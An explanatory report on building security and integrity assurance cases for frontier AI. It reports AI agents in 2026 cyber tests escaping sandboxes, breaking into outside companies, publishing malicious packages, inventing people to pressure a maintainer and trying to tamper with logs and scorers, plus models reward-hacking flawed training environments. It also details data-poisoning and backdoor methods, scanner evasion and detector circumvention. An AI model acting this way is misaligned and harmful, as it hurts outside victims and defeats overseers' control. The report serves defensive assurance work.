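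An attack that gets past a learned detector may not be hard to find. If each variation of an attack has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, an attacker with a copy of the detector can try 100,000 variations offline and will almost certainly find one that works. An assurance case that relies on the detector's low error rate therefore also needs a claim that attackers can neither copy the detector nor query it freely.

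Hired attackers who adapt as they go provide more relevant evidence, but each trial is a whole campaign by a skilled team. If twenty campaigns all failed, a success rate of about 15% would still be plausible. So testing can put a tight bound on accidental errors but only a loose one on deliberate attacks, where a security case needs a tight one. The check on network settings avoids this problem because its claim holds for every input, including any that an attacker picks.

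### Making the doubts explicit

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing assurance cases, makes a missing specification hard to overlook, though it doesn't supply one. An author might write that an intrusion detector caught 95% of staged intrusions and so will catch most real ones. To make this step deductive, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, the author has to add a claim that real intrusions resemble the staged ones. Readers can then see that the case depends on that claim and ask what supports it.

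The method also separates the strength of a claim from the confidence it deserves. In their 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues compare a flat claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", with a weaker claim that gives a probability and a size of loss. The flat claim is stronger but deserves less confidence. They also point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software set how much rigour a given level of risk requires, while frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides how much rigour is enough.

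Assurance 2.0 relies on people to find the important doubts and attach credible numbers to them. Both tasks are difficult when the system is a general-purpose model. To make the numbers reproducible, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured method for combining experts' estimates. They think the idea deserves further study, but it puts a learned component inside the assessment, where its errors could affect every estimate at once.

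Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the company's engineers and decision-makers. They began with a published safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 model was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own.

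The team listed 18 defeaters for its draft, and 11 of them concerned the inherited argument about inability. For example, a model might recognise a test and behave differently. The claims that the model lacked stealth and situational awareness also rested on the same kind of test, so one flaw in that kind of test could undermine both. Another defeater was that an agent might act faster than its overseers could respond, even if it was bad at hiding.

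The team then added controls on the agent's code, made the robots better able to withstand bad software, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Finding such problems on paper is useful because it saves a company money and may prevent injuries. But the trial produced no evidence from real controls and no overall level of confidence, and the draft gave no derivation for its target of one in 10,000. The trial therefore shows that the method can stop a weak case, but doesn't show that a strong one is achievable.

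### Weaknesses that a patch only reduces

A full list of a model's possible weaknesses would help someone writing an assurance case look for defeaters. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND study by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes, which are unrelated to the 31 attack vectors in RAND's SL3 guide. The study covers a system part by part, from the training data and tokenization to the network's layers and user interfaces.

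Most of the classes differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from the data, statistical learning and trade-offs in training, not from a faulty line of code. Many can be only partly patched and can persist from one version to the next. The study finds the greatest overall risk in training data, which an attacker may have poisoned. The text a model reads while it works is another major exposure.

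This changes how an author can answer a defeater. If a tester finds a bug in the gateway, the developer fixes it and cites a test that now passes. But if the log detector sometimes obeys an instruction hidden in a log, such as "ignore the next ten lines", more training may make this rarer without eliminating it. The developer then has to answer the defeater with a control outside the model, for instance by having a conventional program remove free text from the logs, or by letting the model raise alarms but not cancel them.

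Alhajjar and colleagues also want security tests to account for randomness, since a model may respond differently to the same input each time. If the hidden instruction works on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost always see the detector behave correctly, but an attacker who can try it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What suppliers do not provide

The hypothetical developer might buy the model that reviews its infrastructure code. Suppliers of parts for trains, cars and industrial controls give their customers a component safety case, or something like it, that states the conditions under which the supplier's claims hold. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, developers of frontier AI do not currently provide component safety cases.

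Google DeepMind's case was the closest they found, but the fictional robot company could not use it. The top claim covered only Google's internal deployments and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The case also had unresolved defeaters. It was presented as showing that the model lacked an ability, but its argument was in effect that Google could control the model.

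Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want suppliers to provide the conditions of use and the customer's obligations under them, the known failure modes and routes of attack, and capability test results tied to an identified configuration. For the code reviewer, a supplier might report that a named version missed 12% of the flaws that a skilled team had planted in network code, that it did worse on changes of more than 500 lines, and that customers should not let it read comments by strangers. These figures are invented, but a developer could build an argument on similar ones.

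A component case would still leave most of the work to the customer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect that arguments from inability, which hold that a model is safe because it can't do the harm in question, will stop working for the most capable models. They know of no case for the alternative, which is to show that a model is safe in any setting because it is aligned, meaning that its goals match what people intend. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and prove that they work. Because the technology has millions of business users, this difficult work has to be repeated many times, by people who have less information than the supplier.

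### When a model can influence its own case

A learned component can also undermine the argument about itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues treat attacks on the assurance process as a separate route to harm. An AI agent inside a company could, in principle, slant the documents that reviewers read, make the case too complicated for the decision-maker to follow, or create pressure to approve it. An unreliable agent could corrupt the evidence by accident, and a human attacker who controlled the agent could do any of these things. The concern is practical because companies already use models in their own assurance. For example, one of Anthropic's models reviewed the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

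One defence is to make sure the person who signs the case understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which decision-makers record which parts of the case they can explain themselves, where they rely on somebody else's judgement and why, and what they don't understand. For each gap, they state whether the decision depends on it. Tests of their understanding could include defending the case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. The team has designed such tests but not yet tried them on anyone. A senior executive might also fail them even when the case is sound, since nobody masters every part of a large system.

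The developer can protect the evidence more simply by storing raw test results where no AI agent can change them and calculating the summaries with a conventional program. If the log detector's test report lists 950 of 1,000 staged attacks as caught, an auditor should be able to check that count from the raw results without using a model.

### Keeping the case valid after an update

Evidence about a learned component applies to the version that produced it. A customer that uses a model over the internet may not control which version answers. Lee and colleagues note that suppliers can change a model without notice, so the customer can't freeze the configuration it assessed. A developer that runs its own copy can at least choose when to update and confirm the version with a hash.

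The draft case for the robot company handles this by limiting the top claim to three months and suspending the agent's right to merge code after any change of model, such as a move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, until the company has validated the new version. The company has to apply the same rule to changes in the agent's tools and permissions, because the claim is about the whole configuration.

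Repeating the tests is difficult mainly because of the test material. At ten seconds each, 3 million trials take less than four days on 100 copies of the model. But the developer also needs 3 million logs with known answers that neither the model nor the engineers who tuned it have seen, and a set of logs becomes less useful each time the developer uses it. The dependability approach has an advantage here because its claim that no network setting bypasses the limiter does not depend on which model proposes the settings. The claim still holds when the model is replaced, and the developer only has to check whether the new model could affect the network in some other way.

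Confidence can also change between updates. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes qualitative defeaters, which either refute a claim or leave it unchanged, from numerical measures of confidence. A numerical measure would let the developer lower confidence gradually as the system runs, for example when the detector's false alarms increase. The detector records nothing when it misses an intrusion, so confidence based only on live data could stay high while an attacker was inside the cluster. The developer would have to keep staging attacks on the live system, without telling the people who watch the alarms, and count those the detector misses.

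## Showing that a trained model has not been tampered with

The developer's second top claim is that the served model is the one the developer meant to train, and that no outsider or insider has planted any behaviour in it. This claim has to rule out, for example, a log detector that somebody has trained to ignore one particular intruder. Staged attacks would probably not expose such a detector, because it could catch 950 of 1,000 attacks and still raise no alert whenever a log contained a certain account name.

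*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a general political bias, through backdoors, to "secret loyalties", where a model pursues an attacker's interests on its own initiative. Sabotage and broad bias are fairly easy to find because they show up in ordinary use. Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not yet capable enough to have the most sophisticated secret loyalties, but backdoors already work. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, which let users get around the model's safeguards.

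### The process argument and the product argument

A developer can defend the integrity claim in two ways. The process argument is that nobody had an opportunity to plant anything while the developer was making the model. The product argument is that the developer examined the finished model and found nothing planted.

The process argument works backwards from the serving hosts to the data.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
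|---|---|---|
| The hosts serve the approved weights | Attestation and a signed hash | The weights were bad when the developer approved them |
| The approved weights came from the recorded training run | A hash of each checkpoint, computed on saving and checked on loading | Somebody changed the weights in memory during the run |
| The run used only reviewed code | Signatures and a second person's approval | The reviewers missed something |
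| The run used only the recorded data | Write-once storage, source addresses, a log of every filter and edit | Somebody poisoned the data before it arrived |

A matching hash is good evidence that nobody swapped the checkpoint in storage, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint was sound when the hash was computed. The same limit applies to the signed weights on the serving hosts.

The second row is difficult because training changes the weights at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Keeping a copy from each step would let an investigator find when a change was made, but a run of 100,000 steps would leave the hypothetical developer with 100 petabytes of weights. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training repeatable instead. An auditor could then load one checkpoint, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint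 exactly. Today it usually would not match even for a run that nobody had tampered with, because training is not deterministic. Repeating training also takes a lot of compute, and an auditor who repeats a random 1% of the run has only a 1% chance of covering the one stretch that an attacker altered.

Access controls matter most in the later stages of training, where the data is mostly private and an attacker usually needs to be inside the company. An insider can study the data filters before writing poisoned data, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this private data less strictly than web pages. They also worry about executives, who can often override security controls. A rule that two people must approve each change is weak evidence that an executive has not tampered with the model, because the executive may be able to order both people to approve it.

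None of these controls reaches the public web, where much of the training data comes from.

### How much poison an outsider needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger but produced gibberish after it.

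The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same pattern appeared when fine-tuning a finished model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, whether the training data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

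Could an outsider get 250 documents into a real training set? Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a large public crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they swapped poisoned comments into stored copies and ran standard tools for preparing training data. The poison survived text extraction on 71.9% of the pages and then passed the filters on 5.5% of those. So the chance that a poisoned comment on a random page reaches the training set is

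0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting software could manage. Advertisements did not work as a route, because their content never appeared in the extracted text.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type without any help from the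 attacker. The backdoor was meant to make the agent respond to the trigger by downloading and running a script from the attacker's website.

The backdoor survived all the clean training. The largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a model that ran the command on 8% of single tries would score about 93%. But an agent with many users gives an attacker many tries. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into text the agent read, the largest model's figure fell to 10.5%.

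The poison's effectiveness depended heavily on its wording. Documents that imitated a conversation in which the agent obeyed the trigger achieved only 3.2% on the largest model. Documents that stated the rule in prose, for instance in a note about a routine software fix, achieved the 92.7% and also looked more like normal text.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents. At the 0.1% rate, the training set held roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, and an attacker posting comments with Graf's success rate would have to try nearly 400 million pages to place that many. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So the experiments do not show that a few hundred documents can make an agent reliably run an attacker's code.

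The two studies also found opposite effects of model size. In Hu's experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one company over a rival, and found that clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters but under 15% in one with 709 million. The results may differ because a preference and a triggered command behave differently. The developer's model is 125 times larger than the largest one in Hu's study, and neither result justifies citing clean later training as evidence that any poison is gone.

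### Screening the data

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires automated screening and human review of outside data, but they call reliable detection of hostile data an open research problem. They tell companies to invest in solving it, though they are uncertain whether sufficient breakthroughs will come.

Simple arithmetic supports their pessimism. Suppose the developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and its filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through must submit 250,000. If these have the same average length as those in Souly's experiments, they would make up only 0.0042% of the training set. If the filter also flags 0.1% of innocent documents, and a document averages 1,000 tokens, reviewers would receive about 10 million false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would occupy more than 80 people full-time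 for a year.

Some poisoned training data may contain nothing that a filter can detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

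Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to check that the filters catch them. This is a useful test of whether somebody has switched off or weakened a filter, but it is poor evidence that the filter would catch kinds of poison its designers have never seen.

### Testing and inspecting the finished model

If the developer cannot show that the data was clean, it has to look for a backdoor in the model. Ordinary tests do little to reveal one. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and never ran the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second.

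Looking for a hidden loyalty through conversation is no easier. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the best-informed auditors knew whom the model secretly favoured and that certain conditions activated the loyalty. People who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% of those from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in 70% of those from a baseline model of the same size, which had no such training and was responding to extreme prompts. A positive finding therefore scores (0.4 − 0.7) / (0.4 + 0.7), or −0.27, on the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure, which makes it slight evidence that the model has no hidden loyalty. There were only 20 transcripts per model, but an auditor should still run the same test on a clean model before concluding that a suspect one has a hidden loyalty.

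Methods that read the weights or the model's internal activity do better. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, introduced, exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison. It works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a chat, which often makes the model repeat fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples.
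2. It picks out suspicious phrases from those fragments.
3. It tries each phrase in a prompt and ranks them by how strongly the model fixes its attention on the phrase and how predictable its output becomes.

The tester does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For models like these, a scan that finds nothing is good evidence that the model is clean, with a score of 0.78.

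The developer's model is not much like the ones Microsoft tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters. The scanner also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. In tests on six models with a more variable backdoor, one that made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. A spy would gain more from a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program than from one that always prints the same sentence.

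Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts contains the trigger. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks at where they differ most. This method does not rely on the suspect having memorised poisoned training data.

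One of their test models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger were 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that only came close to the trigger were 3.7 above. This matters because a tester who does not know the trigger may still include something close to it. For two other backdoors, close prompts were less than one standard deviation above ordinary ones, so such a tester might have noticed nothing. The method also detected models that hid their abilities or cheated on coding tasks. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's approach on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorised poisoned training data.

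Finding a trusted model for comparison is difficult for a frontier developer. Its previous model may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. If both models have the backdoor, they may respond to the trigger in the same way, so comparing them may not reveal it.

Other results show that backdoor detection depends heavily on what the tester already knows. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a measurement that ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates for every suspect model. An automated search starting from random text never found that trigger, because almost everything else scored about the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to separate triggered inputs from normal ones, scoring over 99% where guessing would score 50%. Such a classifier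 can raise an alarm when an attacker uses a backdoor, but it cannot certify a model before anyone has supplied the trigger.

An attacker who knows the method may also be able to defeat it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, read part of the trigger from the weights of 14 out of 14 small models without running them. Khilar's method failed on all 16 models in which the attacker kept the telltale changes out of the part of the weights it scans. Eight of those models had random noise in the scanned part, and their backdoors still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one attack of this kind on their own method and could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but a determined attacker would try others.

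Even successful detections may overstate how well scanners work. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about a benchmark of poisoned models, warns that crude backdoors often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it. Finding such a backdoor is easier than finding one in a model that works well enough to deploy, which is what the developer needs to do.

An outsider who posted poisoned data on the web in 2024 could not have tested it against a scanner from 2026, but an insider who plants a backdoor during the training run can test it against every scanner the company uses. Inspecting the model therefore works best against outsiders, while access controls and code review work best against insiders, which is a good reason to combine the two arguments. The developer should also keep some of its detection methods secret from the people who train the model, so that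 an insider cannot test a backdoor against them.

A narrower claim is easier to defend. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to guarantee clean data. With such checks, the developer could claim that no planted behaviour can make an agent run an unapproved script on its hosts, without having to show that the model contains no such behaviour. The checks work for commands that a conventional program can recognise as forbidden, but they do little about a model that gives slightly worse advice to one company's competitors.

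### Anthropic's frozen training environments

Even without an attacker, a model can turn out differently from what its developer intended. Anthropic trains Claude partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in environments that automatically score its work. If an environment's scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it.

In February 2026, Anthropic observed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding disclaimer after disclaimer to earn a reward meant for honesty. Because the company had saved checkpoints, it was able to go back to one from before the model learned these behaviors, discarding three days of training. It also changed the training environments.

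By spring, teams were producing environments faster than Anthropic could vet them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to conceal its real reasons. It traced the mistake to several misconfigurations. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and the review process, and set a common specification for environments and rewards. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including exploitable scoring, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before returning to training.

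Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training. Suppose that 100 environments are flawed, the monitors flag 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss nine of those flags. Then 19 flawed environments remain, ten that the monitors missed and nine that the reviewers dismissed. A developer that cites its review process as evidence should therefore report how many flags its reviewers dismissed and how many of those dismissals a second reviewer overturned. Anthropic's account gives neither number, though the company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissal.

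To test how much such flaws matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that flawed environments can corrupt a model, but not how many it takes when they are mixed with good ones.

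Signatures and hashes would not have caught these flaws. As far as Anthropic reports, its own staff built and approved the environments for ordinary reasons, so even a perfect record of authorised changes would have included the flaws. The case also makes deliberate tampering more worrying, because when more than one environment in ten has an accidental defect, an insider can plant a harmful one that looks like another mistake, and a colleague who approves it has a believable excuse.

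### Proposals to attack the process on purpose

In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne proposed that the US government organise attempts to corrupt frontier models. Teams from intelligence agencies would try to break into the training infrastructure. Private specialists would start with some access and try to poison a model. They would use a separate copy of the training system so that they could not ruin a real run. One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and more would take part in the second year. By the third year the exercises could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts. The detailed results would stay secret, but participating companies would share the general lessons. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks.

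They also want voluntary NIST standards that cover integrity as well as theft, a centre where developers and security agencies can exchange warnings about poisoning, and three new government research programmes. The programmes would study how to detect subverted models, secure AI infrastructure, and get useful work from models that nobody fully trusts.

The exercises would measure how often a developer's checks miss a real backdoor, a figure the product argument needs. If specialists planted 20 backdoors in realistic copies and the developer found 18, it could estimate that its checks miss about one in ten backdoors of that kind, and so judge how much a clean scan of its own model shows. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among the field's priorities, although several of that study's authors work for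 Irregular, which sells red-teaming.

Poisoning web data remains the hardest attack to rehearse. Banerjee and Aarne say they are uncertain how to do it, because the poison has to survive every later stage of training before anyone can tell whether it worked. The developer could afford a small copy of the training system, but Graf's and Hu's results disagree about the effect of model size, so it could not assume that its 500-billion-parameter model would respond to the poison as a smaller model does.

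## The 2026 incidents in which models reached outside systems

In 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had planted that behaviour in them. They were taking cybersecurity tests, in which a model typically has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure everything the models could do. That left only the barriers around the test environment and whatever restraint the models had learned in training to protect outsiders.

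Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed cases in which models reached outside systems. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in a sealed sandbox, Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports a similar case involving Meta's AI.

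### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package store that supplied software a model might need to install. The store had internet access so that it could fetch new packages. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called this setup a "highly isolated environment".

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the problem back to May. Agents in training runs could not get files they needed and began leaving notes for each other in the package store. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a difficult hacking benchmark. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents'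 traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders of its incident response understood what the agents' messages meant.

The next day the agents had a new message board and a new way out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, might have the answers to their tests. Using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws, they ran code on 41 of its production server processes, copied four private code repositories and collected more credentials.

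Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's July statement, which describes an attack run from end to end by AI agents and detected largely with AI. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July and connected the two events on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. By then the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

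Impossible tasks made this more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Another OpenAI model also escaped. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day earlier the company had described pausing this model after it left a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

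### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three incidents it found. All three occurred in environments supplied by Irregular, the security company that had worked with Anthropic on confidential computing. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

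- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
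- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything.

On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review missed it because the search did not include the relevant transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally made its task impossible, tried and failed eight times to exit, and then attacked an outside machine.

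### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI gave seven models internet access in 122 test runs so that the models could download tools. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour, and AISI published its findings on 4 August.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox into AISI's other systems.

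Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, since both of its actions came from the same run. These rates are rough because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public instructions and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

### The assumptions that failed

None of the three organisations had published a security case for its tests, but their accounts show what each was relying on.

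| Case | Argument relied on | Assumption that failed | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The package store is the only way out, and it only handles packages | The store has no flaw that a model can exploit | A barrier behind the store, and monitors for model behaviour in these tests |
| Anthropic | The sandbox is offline, so every target in it is fictional | The connection really is closed | A check before each run, and live monitoring |
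| AISI | Models will use the internet only for what the task needs | Newer models will stay in bounds as older ones did | Limits on destinations, and live monitoring |

OpenAI also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately. Its agents shared a credential that let them write to the package store, so they could build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

The three failures need different evidence. Suppose a tester inside the sandbox tries to open an outside web page. In Anthropic's case, the page would have loaded, so a failed attempt would have been strong evidence that the connection was closed, with a Kemeny and Oppenheim score close to 1. In OpenAI's case, the direct attempt would have failed whether or not the package store had a hidden flaw, so that failure would score about 0 as evidence that no model could get out. The test is irrelevant to AISI's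 case because AISI intended the page to load.

A clean history is weak evidence. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to the first three incidents, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs has a 96% chance of showing no problem.

### The model as an attacker inside the boundary

The hypothetical developer's top claim names a criminal group of ten skilled people as an attacker. After July 2026, it also has to include the developer's own model, which starts inside the sandbox with working credentials and can run as a thousand copies at once. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws within weeks. In 2024, RAND's experts thought most criminal groups were unlikely to have many such flaws.

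The worked claim already lists the model as one of five routes by which weights might leave. The cap on outbound data covers that route only if the package store also sits behind the cap. Otherwise, an agent that takes over the store can send the weights out through the store's connection. The developer could instead bring approved packages in through a one-way data diode, so that the store would need no outbound connection.

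An agent also resembles an insider. If a developer's security claim excluded sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic's ASL-3 claim does, and the developer then gave agents standing access to the weights, the claim would not cover theft by those agents.

Even a fully proven claim about weights would not have covered most of what happened. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the company's first three cases. The victims were other companies, and the cap does not stop data as small as a stolen password. The developer therefore also needs a top-level claim that no model under test will act on a system outside the scope its testers have set.

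The evidence for that claim also has to be protected from tampering by the model. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick the test's scorer, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI observed attempts to alter records of the agents' actions but found that none of them had changed the logs its graders and monitors read. A developer who cites logs in a security case should be able to show the same for those logs.

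### Test environments and outside evaluators

A company that considered only what an intruder could steal could easily have left these test environments out of its security case, overlooking what a capable model could do from them. Anthropic's ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, so an attacker who broke in would have found little to steal. Anthropic says in its 31 August account that its company-wide security effort in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

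Hiring a security specialist does not guarantee that someone has checked the network. Irregular is a security company, but neither it nor Anthropic knew about the open connection until the July review. Each could reasonably have thought that the other had checked, so a security case should record who verifies the network and when.

Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A key to an unreleased model with its filters off would be much more valuable to an attacker. METR's initial scan of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked outside systems.

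### What the developers changed

Anthropic says it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation. It also built a classifier that monitors for a model probing its sandbox, trying to escape it or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

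Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

1. The sandbox is offline by default, apart from a connection to the model, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
2. The model first tries to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds.
3. The partner confirms that the task has a solution.
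4. The prompt states what is out of bounds as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), since a statement of fact may turn out to be false.
5. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the run if it leaves the agreed scope.

The first practice is a response to Anthropic's own failure, and the second targets the kind of unknown flaw that OpenAI's models found. A real evaluation can involve thousands of runs, so a model that fails to escape in rehearsal might still succeed later. Anthropic therefore asks partners to rehearse at length.

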